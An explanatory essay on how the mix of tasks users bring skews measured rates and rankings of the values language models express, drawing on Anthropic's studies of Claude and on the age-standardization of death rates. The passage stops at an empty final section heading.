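# How the mix of user tasks distorts estimates of the values language models express

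## How researchers count the values a model expresses

Chat assistants such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT run on large language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to text. Many requests to these assistants have no single correct answer. When someone asks whether to take a new job or how to word an apology, the assistant has to put some considerations ahead of others, such as candour ahead of tact or safety ahead of convenience. Researchers call the considerations that show in a reply the values the model expresses. Developers try to shape those values in training and want to know whether the training worked.

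*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic researchers, counted the values Claude expressed in a large sample of real conversations. It reported helpfulness in 23.4% of them and clarity in 16.6%. These percentages depend on both what users asked and how Claude tends to answer. If users only asked an assistant to shorten product descriptions, for example, it would express clarity often, whatever values it would express on other requests. A change in what users ask can therefore look like a change in how the model tends to answer.

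Here, a *value expression* is a consideration about what is good or ought to be done that a labeller finds stated or shown in a model's reply. *Value prevalence* is the share of conversations in a sample in which the model expresses a given value. Both depend on the judgment of the labeller, the person or system that reads each reply and decides which values it expresses. In Anthropic's studies of Claude, the labeller is another Claude model.

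### From one conversation to a headline figure

To count the values Claude expresses, Huang and colleagues first took a random sample of 700,000 conversations that users on Claude.ai's free and Pro plans had between 18 and 25 February 2025. Of these, 91.0% were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Many of these conversations give Claude little occasion to express a value, so a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, sorted them into four levels by how much subjective judgment the request called for. A question about the capital of France is level 1. A request to debug a function is level 2, since the code has to work even if there are several ways to fix it. How to structure a new application is level 3 because the answer depends on the user's needs, and whether to become a vegetarian is level 4. The filter kept levels 3 and 4 as "subjective" conversations, which came to 308,210, or 44.0% of the sample. Every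 prevalence figure in the study describes only these conversations, because nobody labelled the values in the other 56%. Helpfulness surely appears there too, so its 23.4% prevalence doesn't describe everything Claude wrote that week. If the filter had also kept level 2, the pool would have included much more debugging and explaining, and the percentages would probably have changed.

Next, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each remaining transcript. Its instructions were to look for user values that the assistant endorses and helps achieve, values the assistant promotes through its own choices and framing, considerations it raises that the user had not, and values that a redirected request implies. The model wrote two or three sentences of reasoning, then either named each value in one to four words, without a preset list to choose from, or wrote "none".

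For privacy reasons, no human could read the Claude.ai transcripts, so Huang and colleagues illustrated the procedure with a conversation from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. In it, a user complains that the title of a shop listing for artificial desserts is too long and hard to read, and asks for a shorter one with no numbers or duplicate words. The assistant replies with an eight-word title. The filter classified the conversation as subjective, and the labeller assigned it four values: helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. If the conversation had been in the Claude.ai sample, it would have added one to the count for each of those values.

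In a separate pass, Claude 3.5 Haiku identified the task the user had set in each conversation, and a clustering procedure grouped the answers into 6,745 narrow tasks, 458 broader ones and 30 at the top level. Further passes recorded the values that users stated and rated the assistant's response to them on a scale from strong support to strong resistance. Strong resistance covers replies that refuse the request or openly oppose the user's values.

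The privacy system gives researchers totals rather than labels for individual conversations, and it discards any label that applies to only one or a few conversations. By default, the totals combine at most two features, such as value and task. The resulting list had 3,307 distinct values. Huang and colleagues grouped these by similarity of meaning into 266 clusters, then 26, then five, and edited the cluster names by hand.

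The final step is a division. Roughly 72,000 conversations carried the label helpfulness, and 72,000 over 308,210 gives the 23.4%.

### Share of conversations and share of mentions

The labeller named an average of 4.0 values per conversation and found none in only 1.4% of conversations. The sample therefore contains about 1.23 million mentions of values, and an analyst can calculate each value's share of these mentions instead of its share of conversations. The table gives both shares for the ten most common values. The middle column shows Huang and colleagues' figures for the share of conversations, and the right column divides them by 4.0 to approximate the share of mentions.

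| Value | Share of subjective conversations | Approximate share of all value mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 23.4% | 5.9% |
| Professionalism | 22.9% | 5.7% |
| Transparency | 17.4% | 4.4% |
| Clarity | 16.6% | 4.2% |
| Thoroughness | 14.3% | 3.6% |
| Efficiency | 6.6% | 1.7% |
| Technical excellence | 6.1% | 1.5% |
| Authenticity | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| Analytical rigor | 5.5% | 1.4% |
| Accuracy | 5.3% | 1.3% |

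*Values in the Wild* reports both shares of value occurrences and shares of conversations, which are easy to confuse. Huang and colleagues write that the top five values make up nearly 24% of all occurrences. The five prevalences add up to 94.6%, and a quarter of that is just under 24%, which is consistent with their figure. The share of conversations that contain at least one of the five is a different figure. It is at least 23.4%, the prevalence of helpfulness alone, and could in principle be as high as 94.6% if the five values never occurred together.

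The paper divides all instances of value expression into five broad categories: 31.4% are practical, 22.2% epistemic (related to knowledge and reasoning), 21.4% social, 13.9% protective and 11.1% personal. A caption in *Values in the wild*, Anthropic's web summary of the paper, describes these percentages as shares of conversations, which seems to be a mistake. The paper must be right, because the percentages add up to exactly 100. A typical conversation has four value labels, often from more than one category, so shares of conversations would overlap and add up to well over 100%.

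Other figures are reported without a clear denominator. Huang and colleagues write that three-quarters of the 3,307 values occur less than 0.04% of the time. This means each of these values appeared in fewer than about 125 conversations if the percentage is a share of conversations, or had fewer than about 500 mentions if it is a share of mentions.

The choice also affects comparisons between models. Suppose a newer model writes longer replies, and the labeller finds eight values in each instead of four, while the prevalence of helpfulness stays at 23.4% of conversations. Its share of mentions would halve to 2.9%, only because the labeller found more of the other values. Prevalence avoids this problem, but it counts a value once whether it runs through the whole reply or appears in a single line.

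### How well people agreed with the labels

Six annotators checked the output by hand, using conversations that users had submitted as feedback for research, which may not resemble ordinary traffic. The filter correctly classified 97.8% (±3.6 points) of 90 conversations as subjective or objective. For 80 conversations, the values that the labeller found in the assistant's replies matched human judgment in 98.8% of cases (±3.3 points). Agreement was somewhat lower for the users' values (93.8%) and for the response label (90.0%). For the response label, annotators struggled to tell mild support from strong.

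The 98.8% agreement (one disagreement in 80) is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the annotators did not label the conversations blind. They thought of the values they would have named, then judged whether the machine's list covered these well and whether its reasoning read too much or too little into the reply. An annotator could have approved either "helpfulness, efficiency, clarity" or "conciseness, practicality" for the dessert title, but the two lists would add to the counts of different values. The check therefore supports the claim that the labels describe the replies reasonably, but it does not show how much the 23.4% would change with a different, equally sensible labeller. Huang and colleagues also did not measure how well the annotators agreed with one another, which they name as a limitation. They did not recheck the task label because they took that procedure unchanged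 from the paper on Clio, Anthropic's privacy tool, which had its own validation.

### Why a label does not show that the model holds the value

Huang and colleagues define a value as a consideration that guides how the model settles on a response, and they judge this from the response alone. The definition is deliberately broad and includes values that a model acts on without stating them. It draws on revealed preference theory, the idea in economics that people's choices reveal their preferences.

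The definition also includes values that seem unlike the model's own. Huang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to write religious prayers. Devotion plainly guides what goes into the prayers, so "religious devotion" fits the definition and the labeller may well record it. Huang and colleagues doubt that anyone can say Claude holds that value, but they add that because Claude refuses some content, its willingness to write the prayers implies some acceptance of what they express. This seems true, but it is weak evidence that Claude holds the value, because acceptance in that sense extends to nearly everything Claude agrees to write, including prayers for two religions that contradict each other.

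The annotators found the confusion worse with material meant for real use, such as marketing copy, than with short stories. When users asked for persuasive social media posts, the response labeller too often recorded strong support for the user's values, because the task was to argue for those values. The dessert title is a milder case. The user asked for something short and readable, the assistant provided it, and the counts for efficiency and clarity each rose by one. If twice as many people ask for prayers next month, the prevalence of devotion will rise even if the model hasn't changed.

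Anthropic kept to this reading in a later study from 2026. It explicitly declines to attribute values to Claude as an agent and claims only to describe normative patterns in its responses, according to The Decoder's news report *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

### How the labelling method moves the numbers

Huang and colleagues also ran a stricter version of the labelling prompt on the same replies. It counted only values that the assistant put into words, and told the labeller to ignore the politeness and professionalism that people expect of any assistant. With this prompt, helpfulness fell from 23.4% to 2.5%, and professionalism from 22.9% to 0.9%. Thoroughness, fifth in the original ranking, came first with 4.0%.

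The broad prompt deliberately counts ordinary helpfulness. Annotators had trouble separating it from helpfulness that goes beyond what an assistant normally does, and the team considered leaving it out. They kept it because service values make up so much of what Claude expresses. That decision is defensible, but which values top the table depends on it. The strict prompt also draws more heavily on conversations where Claude strongly resisted the user. The labeller found a stated value in 91.4% of these, but in only 36.9% of conversations where the user had expressed no values.

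Similarly, a modest difference in prompt wording changed the share of conversations with no user values by 19 points. Under one prompt, which covered only values that users stated outright, 54.9% of conversations had none. The prompt for the response label also covered values that users strongly implied, and under it 35.7% of conversations had none to respond to.

When a labeller names values freely and stops after about four, prevalence measures something like salience, meaning how often a value is among the few that seem most worth mentioning. In the second WildChat example, a user presses the assistant to prove that foreign-exchange trading is forbidden in Islam. The assistant explains how scholars disagree and recommends consulting one. The labeller named epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality and deference to expertise. The assistant also supplied relevant information, but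 the labeller left out helpfulness because other values came first, not because it judged helpfulness absent.

Free naming also splits near-synonyms into separate counts. Among the stated values, intellectual honesty is at 2.6% and honesty is at 2.0%. Merging the two would give a figure between 2.6% and 4.6%, depending on how often they occur together. At the upper end, the merged value would pass thoroughness as the most common stated value.

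*Claude's values across models and languages*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, used a fixed list. The researchers grouped the 3,307 values by hand into 339 and had Claude mark each one as present or absent in each of 309,815 new conversations. Because Claude had to judge every value whatever the task, broad values such as helpfulness would probably be marked much more often than if Claude had named values freely. The method also misses any value outside the list, and Claude may mark some values as present on weak evidence. Because the methods differ, percentages from the 2025 and 2026 studies measure different things, and a rise from one to the other would not be evidence that Claude had changed.

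In both studies a Claude model labelled Claude's replies. Anthropic acknowledges that this may bias the results towards behaviour close to the model's own principles, including helpfulness, while Huang and colleagues add that Claude may also be better placed to recognise those principles. The bias distorts comparisons within one study less than it distorts absolute figures, provided that the labeller treats all the replies alike. The labeller may not have done so in 2026, because Claude Sonnet 4.6, which assigned the labels according to The Decoder, was also one of the three models compared. Even an impartial labeller using the same list for two samples can find different prevalences because the users wanted different things.

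## Splitting a headline figure into task mix and within-task rates

Splitting a value's prevalence into task mix and within-task rates separates what users asked from how the model answered. The *task mix* is the share of each kind of task in a sample of conversations. A *within-task rate* is the share of conversations involving one kind of task in which the model expresses the value. The value's prevalence is the average of its within-task rates, weighted by each task's share of the sample.

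### Deriving the formula by counting conversations

In an invented sample of 10,000 conversations with one model, users want technical help in 7,000 and personal advice in 2,500. The other 500 are borderline requests, which the model might reasonably refuse because the answer could do harm. A labeller finds helpfulness in 2,800 of the technical conversations, 500 of the advice conversations and 25 of the borderline ones. The total is 3,325, so the prevalence of helpfulness is 33.25%.

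The within-task rates are 40% (2,800 out of 7,000), 20% (500 out of 2,500) and 5% (25 out of 500). The task mix is 70%, 25% and 5%. Multiplying each rate by its task's share gives 28%, 5% and 0.25% of the whole sample, which again add up to 33.25%.

For any number of tasks, the formula is:

P(v) = Σ P(t) × P(v given t)

The prevalence of value v is P(v) = Σ P(t) × P(v given t), where P(t) is the share of conversations on task t, P(v given t) is the within-task rate, and Σ means adding up over all the tasks. If there are N conversations, with N(t) on task t, and the model expresses v in N(v,t) of those on task t, then P(t) is N(t)/N and P(v given t) is N(v,t)/N(t). Their product is N(v,t)/N. As long as each conversation belongs to exactly one task, adding these products over the tasks counts every conversation with v exactly once, so the sum is P(v).

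This split is the law of total probability applied to a sample. It holds for any model and any users because it only regroups a count. The groups can also be languages or other categories. Anthropic sampled equally from 20 languages for its 2026 study, so an overall prevalence from that sample would give each language a weight of about 5%, regardless of how much people use it on Claude.ai.

Demographers have long used the same arithmetic for deaths. A population's crude death rate is its total deaths divided by its size. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, write it as a sum over age groups, with ages in place of tasks and deaths in place of values. *Age Standardization of Death Rates* (Anderson and Rosenberg, 1998) gives a made-up example with two groups of 10,000 people. Group A has 50 deaths per 1,000 people and group B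 has 40, but group B's death rate is higher at every age: 30 against 20 among people under 25, 50 against 40 among those aged 25 to 64, and 70 against 60 among those 65 or older. Group A's overall rate is higher only because 60% of its members are 65 or older, compared with 10% of group B.

### One model with two sets of users

Now suppose the labeller also looks for harm prevention in the invented sample. The model expresses it in 1% of technical conversations, 15% of advice conversations and 70% of borderline requests. Later, different users bring the same model a different mix of tasks, but its within-task rates don't change.

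| Kind of task | Helpfulness rate | Harm-prevention rate | Share of first sample | Share of second sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical help | 40% | 1% | 70% | 20% |
| Personal advice | 20% | 15% | 25% | 40% |
| Borderline requests | 5% | 70% | 5% | 40% |

In the first sample, harm prevention has a prevalence of 0.7% + 3.75% + 3.5% = 7.95%, compared with 33.25% for helpfulness. In the second, harm prevention has a prevalence of 0.2% + 6% + 28% = 34.2%, compared with 8% + 8% + 2% = 18% for helpfulness. The whole difference between the samples is a *mix effect*, the part of a difference in prevalence that comes from different task mixes. Someone who saw only the totals could easily conclude that the developer had retrained the model to be more cautious.

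The term has a wider use in statistics. Armstrong and Wattenberg, in *Visualizing Statistical Mix Effects and Simpson's Paradox*, describe mix effects as a widespread problem that can mislead people who read charts. Mix effects also occur in official figures. Anderson and Rosenberg report that the crude US death rate rose from 852.2 to 880.0 per 100,000 between 1979 and 1995, as the population aged. When they held the age distribution fixed at that of 1940, the rate fell by 12.6% over the same period.

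The two task mixes in the invented example probably differ much more than the mixes from two ordinary weeks on the same service would. The first calculation only describes a sample, but the second predicts what would happen if users brought other tasks. Health statisticians make predictions of this kind when they adjust for age. *Annual Reports* on cancer in the United States, for example, adjust each year's rate to the age distribution of 2000, and *A General formulation for standardization of rates* (2008) explains the result as the rate that year would have had with that age distribution. For a language model, the prediction holds only if the within-task rates stay the same when the mix changes. The example assumes they do, but on a real service, a surge of borderline requests might come from people who ask for more dangerous things than earlier users did. Harm prevention on borderline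 requests might then rise above 70%, even with the same model.

The formula also can't recover the within-task rates from a headline figure, because many sets of rates can give the same figure, and these sets can predict quite different figures for other users. If the within-task rates for helpfulness were 35%, 30% and 25% instead of 40%, 20% and 5%, the first sample would still give 33.25%, but the second would give 29% instead of 18%. Keiding and Clayton quote a similar warning from the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa, who wrote in 1964 that no single summary can replace a detailed comparison of the specific rates.

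### Where two values swap places

It's easiest to find the point where harm prevention overtakes helpfulness if we leave out personal advice. Let b be the share of borderline requests, so that technical help makes up the remaining 1 − b. Then:

Helpfulness = 0.40(1 − b) + 0.05b = 0.40 − 0.35b

Harm prevention = 0.01(1 − b) + 0.70b = 0.01 + 0.69b

The two prevalences are equal when 0.39 = 1.04b, which gives b = 0.375. When 37.5% of requests are borderline, both values therefore have a prevalence of about 26.9%. Harm prevention is more prevalent than helpfulness only when the share of borderline requests is above 37.5%.

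Helpfulness leads by 39 points on technical help and trails by 65 on borderline requests, so it loses its overall lead when borderline requests reach 39/(39 + 65), or 37.5%, of the mix. The further a value trails on one task, the smaller the share of that task needed to erase its overall lead.

Personal advice lowers the crossing point, because helpfulness leads by only 5 points there. With no technical conversations, harm prevention would overtake helpfulness once borderline requests made up about 7.1% of the sample (5/70). If advice stays at 25%, as in the first sample, the crossing point is about 29.3%. The share of borderline requests at which this model starts to look more cautious than helpful therefore depends on what the other users ask for.

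### How far the task mix can move a figure

A weighted average lies between the smallest and largest numbers in it. In the example, helpfulness stays between 5% and 40% and harm prevention between 1% and 70%, whatever the task mix. A figure reaches either limit only if every user brings the same kind of task.

If a value has the same rate on every task, changing the task mix can't change its prevalence. Suppose the model expresses politeness in 15% of conversations of each kind. The prevalence of politeness is then 15% in both samples and any other, because the task shares always add up to one. A mix effect therefore requires both a change in the mix and a value whose rate differs between the tasks that gained share and those that lost it.

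A tighter limit applies when we know how much the mix changed. Between the two samples, technical help loses 50 points of share and the other two tasks gain them, so half of the sample has in effect changed task. Helpfulness would fall most if that whole half moved from the task with the highest rate, 40%, to the one with the lowest, 5%. The fall would then be 17.5 points. The actual fall is 15.25 points because some of the share went to advice instead.

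A change in task mix can't change a value's prevalence by more than the share of the sample that changed task, multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest within-task rates. That gap is at most 100 points, so if 2% of the sample changes task, the mix alone can't move any value's prevalence by more than 2 points. A 10-point jump in a week when the mix hardly changed must come mostly from the within-task rates.

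These limits can also help check published percentages. Huang and colleagues report technical excellence in 6.1% of all subjective conversations. They give a figure of 5.9% for software development, without saying what it is a percentage of. If it were a share of conversations, technical excellence would have to be more common outside software development than in it, averaging above 6.1% across all other tasks. This is hard to believe, especially as the figure for creative writing is at most 1.9%. The software figure is more likely a share of value mentions. Technical excellence makes up only about 1.5% of mentions overall, so 5.9% within software development would make sense.

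A change in the task mix can reverse the order of two values only if their order differs between tasks. Helpfulness leads harm prevention by 39 points on technical help and 5 on personal advice, but trails by 65 on borderline requests. The overall gap is the average of these three gaps, weighted by the task mix. It is 25.3 points in the first sample and −16.2 in the second. If helpfulness led on every task, it would lead overall under any mix. When the order does differ, each value comes first under some mix, though real users may never bring that mix.

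According to Keiding and Clayton's history, the statisticians Karl Pearson and J. F. Tocher used the same algebra in 1915 to compare death rates in two populations, which required applying a common age distribution to both. Two values counted in the same conversations already share a task mix, so if one is more common than the other on every task, it is also more common overall. As with groups A and B, this is not guaranteed when we compare one value across two models whose users bring different tasks.

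### Why a rank is more fragile than a rate

Politeness is at 15% in both samples, but its rank changes. It ranks second in the first sample, behind helpfulness at 33.25% and ahead of harm prevention at 7.95%. It ranks third in the second sample, because harm prevention rises to 34.2% while helpfulness falls only to 18%. A value's prevalence depends only on its own within-task rates and the task mix, but its rank also depends on the within-task rates of the other values.

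Huang and colleagues' figures for two versions of Claude show a similar effect. Clarity ranked fourth for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and third for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its prevalence hardly changed, from 16.6% to 17.0%. It moved up because transparency dropped from 18.2% to 15.0%, and it would have ranked third even if it had stayed at 16.6%. Whatever caused the drop in transparency, clarity's new rank is no evidence that the newer model put more emphasis on it.

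The order of two values can also flip after a small change in their rates and stay the same after a large one. In the version of the example with only technical and borderline tasks, increasing the share of borderline requests from 37% to 38% lowers helpfulness by 0.35 percentage points and raises harm prevention by 0.69, which is enough to reverse their order. Increasing the share from 0% to 37% raises harm prevention from 1% to 26.5% but leaves the order unchanged.

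The rankings of causes of death that agencies often publish show the same effect. US health agencies used the age distribution of 1940 as their standard for decades and then switched to that of 2000, which gives more weight to the old. The same 1995 death rates give 503.9 deaths per 100,000 under the old standard and 918.5 under the new one, according to Anderson and Rosenberg. Martin's *Age Standardization of Death Rates in New Jersey* reports that the new weights also affected the order of the state's leading causes of death. Such a switch raises the rate for a cause that mostly kills old people relative to one that mostly kills the young, although nobody's risk of dying has changed.

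Helpfulness leads professionalism by only half a point at the top of Claude's table, so a small change in task mix could reverse their order. The gap is probably not sampling error, because with 308,210 conversations the usual 95% margin on each figure is only about 0.15 points. A larger sample would make the order for that week more certain, but the order could still change the week after if the task mix changed. Suppose that helpfulness leads professionalism by 15 points on one task and trails by 10 on another. Moving 2% of all conversations from the first task to the second would eliminate the lead.

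### Conversations with several tasks

The formula works only if each conversation belongs to one task, but a user may ask for help with a script and then ask whether to quit the job that requires it. Huang and colleagues classified each conversation by its main purpose, so this conversation would probably count as technical help.

With one label per conversation, the identity still holds exactly, but the within-task rates become harder to interpret. The rate for technical help now includes values that the model expressed while giving career advice in conversations labeled technical help. If more technical users go on to ask about their careers, the rate of harm prevention within technical help may rise because the actual mix of tasks has changed, even though the model and the recorded mix have not.

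Broad task categories hide differences in the mix of tasks within them. Suppose technical help consists of debugging, where the helpfulness rate is 30%, and software design, where it is 60%. If two-thirds of the technical conversations are debugging, the combined rate is 40%. If only a third are, it is 50%. Keiding and Clayton describe a case from 1882, when the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard compared doctors' deaths with those of the general male population. His data included 341 doctors' deaths, more than the 301 expected from national death rates for men of the same ages, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. When he used separate rates for Copenhagen, provincial towns and rural districts, the expected number rose to 392 and the doctors looked relatively healthy.

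Allowing several task labels per conversation creates a different problem, double counting. Take 100 conversations, of which 60 are purely technical, 30 are purely advice and 10 are both. Suppose helpfulness appears in 24 of the technical conversations, 6 of the advice conversations and 5 of the mixed ones, which makes its prevalence 35%. If the mixed conversations count under both tasks, technical help has 70 conversations, 29 of them with helpfulness, and advice has 40, 11 of them with helpfulness. The formula now gives 29% + 11%, or 40%, because it counts the five mixed conversations with helpfulness twice.

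An analyst can restore the correct total by making "technical help and advice" a category of its own, or by counting each mixed conversation as half of one under each task. The first option soon produces too many categories, since even 30 broad tasks make 435 possible pairs. The second credits half of each value expression to advice, even if the model expressed the value only while fixing a script. Labelling each request separately would avoid this, but prevalence would then be a share of requests rather than of conversations, and long conversations would count for more.

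### Tasks missing from the sample

If nobody in a sample brings a certain task, its share is zero and its within-task rate is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. The analyst can still describe that sample by leaving the task out of the sum. But the sample provides no evidence of how the model would respond to the task, so any prediction for users who do bring it has to allow for every rate from 0% to 100%.

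Suppose a sample is 80% technical help and 20% personal advice, with the same rates as before, so the prevalence of harm prevention is 3.8%. Then suppose borderline requests become 10% of conversations, while the other two tasks stay in the same 4:1 ratio. The known tasks contribute 90% of 3.8%, or about 3.4%. Borderline requests could add anything from 0 to 10 points, so the prevalence lies between 3.4% and 13.4%. The width of this range always equals the share of the unseen task. If the model's true rate on borderline requests is 70%, the prevalence is 10.4%, but that rate can't be estimated from the first sample, which contains no such requests.

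The same calculation applies to the 56% of conversations that Huang and colleagues never labelled for values. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the remaining 44%. Its prevalence in the full sample could therefore range from 10.3%, if the labeller would have found it in none of the unlabelled conversations, to 66.3%, if it would have found it in all of them. Neither extreme is plausible, but the labelled data alone can't narrow the range.

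A task that users did bring can still be missing from published data, because Anthropic's privacy system drops the rarest labels. Tasks just common enough to be kept can have imprecise rates. The 6,745 narrow tasks in the 2025 study average only about 46 conversations each, so many of the within-task rates must be based on fewer than that. Suppose an analyst has a sample of 400 conversations with the first invented mix, including only 20 borderline requests, and finds harm prevention in 14 of those 20. The estimated rate is 70%, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. Borderline requests make up only 5% of that sample, so the uncertainty adds about one point to the margin on the total. If the analyst uses the same rate to predict the total for the second mix, where borderline requests make up 40%, it adds about eight points.

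## When task mix is a confound and when it is part of the answer

Whether the task mix distorts a prevalence figure depends on what someone wants to learn from it. A consumer agency may ask which values users encounter in their conversations. A developer may ask whether its new model responds differently from the old one to the same requests, and a researcher may ask which values rank highest in one model. All three could start from the same logs, but they would need to treat the task mix differently.

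### Which values users actually meet

The agency should use the observed task mix. If it wants to know how often people get a warning about possible harm, it should count the warnings in the conversations people had, because any other mix would describe hypothetical users. Similarly, a country that wants to know how many funerals to expect needs its crude death rate rather than an age-adjusted one.

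The agency still has to decide whether it cares about conversations or people. Prevalence is a share of conversations, so heavy users count for more. Suppose ten programmers have ten conversations each and 100 other people have one each. The model expresses harm prevention in none of the programmers' conversations and in 20 of the other 100. The prevalence is 10% (20 of 200 conversations), but about 18% of users (20 of 110) have seen the model express the value. Huang and colleagues sampled conversations, so their 23.4% for helpfulness isn't the share of users who saw the model express it.

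### Whether two models differ on the same tasks

The developer needs to know what each model does with the same requests, but comparing two headline figures can be misleading because of *confounding*. Confounding occurs when some other factor affects the outcome and also differs between the groups being compared, so the observed difference isn't the difference made by the thing under study. Here the thing under study is the model, the outcome is whether a value appears in the reply, and the other factor is the task mix. The usual definition also requires that the other factor not be an effect of the thing under study, but the model can affect the task mix.

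Suppose the two invented samples from the previous section came from an old model and a new one that express harm prevention at the same rate within each task. The entire 26.25-point difference in its prevalence would then be due to confounding by task mix.

Anthropic tried to remove this problem in its 2026 study by controlling for each conversation's task, its topic and the values the user expressed. Its stated aim was to measure the values Claude expressed rather than differences in what users asked or how they asked it. The resulting figures address the developer's question. Anthropic also says that users may encounter a different mix of values with different Claude models. That is plausible for someone who makes the same requests of each model, but the agency couldn't use the controlled figures to learn what each model's own users encounter, because those users may make different requests.

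### Which values rank highest in one model

The researcher's ranking involves only one model and one set of conversations, and it doesn't estimate an effect that the task mix could bias. When the order of two values differs between tasks, there is no overall order until someone decides how much each task counts. Calling the task mix a confound suggests instead that the model has a true ranking of values, which would appear if the distortion were removed.

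"Composition" is therefore a better word, because the overall ranking is composed of the rankings on each task, in proportions set by either users or the analyst. The analyst should state a *reference mix*, a set of task shares for averaging the within-task rates, and say why it suits the purpose.

The result of weighting tasks equally depends on how the analyst divides them, so equal weights are not a neutral choice. With the invented rates for technical help, personal advice and borderline requests, equal weights put harm prevention first, at 28.7% against 21.7% for helpfulness. If the analyst splits technical help into debugging and software design, each with the same rates as technical help, equal weights over the four tasks put helpfulness first, at 26.25% against 21.75% for harm prevention. The order reverses even though the users and the model are the same.

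A reference mix can still be sensible. To describe ordinary use, researchers could use the observed mix from a named month. A safety team might instead give most of the weight to requests where a bad answer would do serious harm. The two mixes can produce different rankings, and both rankings can be correct because they answer different questions.

Anthropic's 2026 results depend on a similar, easily overlooked choice of which models to include. One of the study's scales runs from deference to caution, with zero at the mean of all the sampled conversations, which were split equally among three models. On that scale, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is 0.14 standard deviations towards deference, Opus 4.6 is 0.09 towards deference, and Opus 4.7 is 0.24 towards caution. If the researchers had left out Opus 4.7 and kept the same scale, the mean would have moved to about 0.115 on the deference side, and Opus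 4.6 would have leaned slightly towards caution. The gap of 0.05 between Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have stayed the same. Whether Opus 4.6 leans towards deference therefore depends on the other models in the pool.

### The argument from a changed ranking

People who read value rankings often want to know something about the model itself. Suppose harm prevention overtakes helpfulness between one month and the next. The case against concluding that the model has changed goes like this:

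1. A model's *disposition* is how it would respond to each kind of task, whether or not users bring it.
2. The prevalence of a value weights the model's responses on each task by that task's share of conversations.
3. The task shares are facts about the users and not about the model.
4. Therefore a changed ranking does not, by itself, show a changed disposition.

The second premise is the identity from the previous section. The conclusion is only that a ranking can change while the disposition stays the same, so one possible case is enough to establish it.

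By the same reasoning, a stable prevalence doesn't show that the model's disposition is stable. Suppose borderline requests rise from 2% to 3.6% of traffic, while the model's rate of harm prevention on them falls from 90% to 50%. These requests contribute 1.8 percentage points to the overall prevalence of harm prevention both before and after. Huang and colleagues write that conversational data alone can't fully determine a model's underlying values.

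The third premise is false as stated, though the argument can hold without it. The first is also open to challenge because it depends on what we mean by a disposition, which personality psychologists have argued about for decades.

### How a model affects its own task mix

Users choose a model for a task partly because of what the model does well. In the sample of Claude 3 Opus conversations Huang and colleagues collected in early 2025, the most common task was writing academic papers (17.2%), followed by creative writing (15.3%). Price, reputation and an app's default setting probably matter too. Some of these reasons are facts about the model and others aren't, so in the third premise we can't treat the whole mix as something users bring from outside.

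Refusals could have a stronger effect. In an invented example, a strict model expresses harm prevention in response to 90% of borderline requests, and a lax model does so for 50%. Borderline requests make up 2% of the strict model's traffic and 10% of the lax model's. For simplicity, neither model expresses harm prevention in response to any other request.

| | Strict model | Lax model |
|---|---|---|
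| Harm-prevention rate on borderline requests | 90% | 50% |
| Borderline share of its own traffic | 2% | 10% |
| Prevalence with its own traffic | 1.8% | 5% |
| Prevalence if borderline requests were 2% | 1.8% | 1% |
| Prevalence if borderline requests were 10% | 9% | 5% |

The headline figures make the lax model look almost three times as concerned with preventing harm as the strict model. But the strict model looks more concerned whenever both are measured on the same mix of tasks and that mix includes borderline requests.

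The strictness may have caused the low figure. Suppose the strict model started with 10,000 conversations a month, of which 1,000 were borderline. It expressed harm prevention in 900 of those, a prevalence of 9% across all conversations. Most of the people who made borderline requests got refusals and went elsewhere, and later only 184 of 9,184 monthly conversations were borderline. The prevalence fell to 1.8%, although the model responded to each request exactly as before.

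In that case the models' behaviour causes the difference in task mix, so the mix isn't a confounder in the strict sense. Whether to hold it fixed depends on what the developer wants to know. To learn how the two models respond to the same requests, the developer should hold the mix fixed and conclude that the strict model expresses harm prevention more. If it plans to replace the lax model with the strict one and wants to predict how often users will see harm prevention expressed, it should let the mix change. Prevalence would rise from 5% to 9% if borderline users had no alternative, and might eventually fall to 1.8% if they did.

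How often this happens is unclear. Huang and colleagues took samples from single weeks and didn't look at longer-term patterns, so we can't tell from their data whether users who were refused came back with other requests, rephrased the same one or left. Rephrasing would raise the share of borderline requests rather than lower it, because one user could start several conversations. Both the direction and the size of the effect are therefore uncertain.

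People also shape the situations they meet. In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, Mischel and Shoda (1995) describe people who are highly sensitive to rejection, who tend to look for reassuring partners but may become coercive when they perceive rejection. This can lead to the rejection they feared. Mischel and Shoda suggest that the kinds of situations a person typically meets, if stable, are an important individual difference in their own right. Something similar could apply to models. If a model reliably attracts or repels certain requests, its task mix is worth reporting as a separate finding, and publishing only figures for a standard mix would omit this finding.

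The model can also affect the task shares through its influence on the labels. Huang and colleagues labeled tasks with the prompt "What task is the AI assistant in the conversation asked to perform?" The question is about the request, but the conversation also includes the model's replies, which may influence the label. If someone asks how to recover messages from a partner's phone, a helpful reply makes the conversation look like technical support, while a warning about privacy makes it look like a request to spy on someone.

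Suppose the strict and lax models each get the same 1,000 requests, of which 100 are ambiguous in this way. The strict model warns the user in 90 of these and the lax model in 50. If the labeller marks a conversation as borderline exactly when the reply contains a warning, 9% of the strict model's requests and 5% of the lax model's will seem borderline, and both models will have a harm-prevention rate of 100% on them. The analyst would attribute the whole four-point difference in prevalence to the task mix, even though only the responses differed. Real labels surely depend on the reply much less than this. An analyst could avoid the problem by labelling the task from the user's first message alone, but would then miss tasks that only become clear later.

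The same worry applies to the filter that decides which conversations count as subjective, because it also read the whole transcript. In samples from the same week, it kept 62.1% of conversations with Claude 3 Opus and 43.1% of those with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The main reason is probably the academic and creative writing that users brought to Opus, but a model that adds personal judgment to factual answers could also cause the filter to keep some of its conversations.

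So we should drop the third premise. But the argument only needs the weaker premise that task shares *can* change for reasons unrelated to how the model responds. For example, a school holiday can remove homework from the mix, and a link from another product can bring in thousands of users with a new kind of request. With the weaker premise, we can still conclude that a changed ranking doesn't by itself show a changed disposition, but we can no longer conclude that the task mix carries no information about the model.

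### Does an average over situations describe a disposition?

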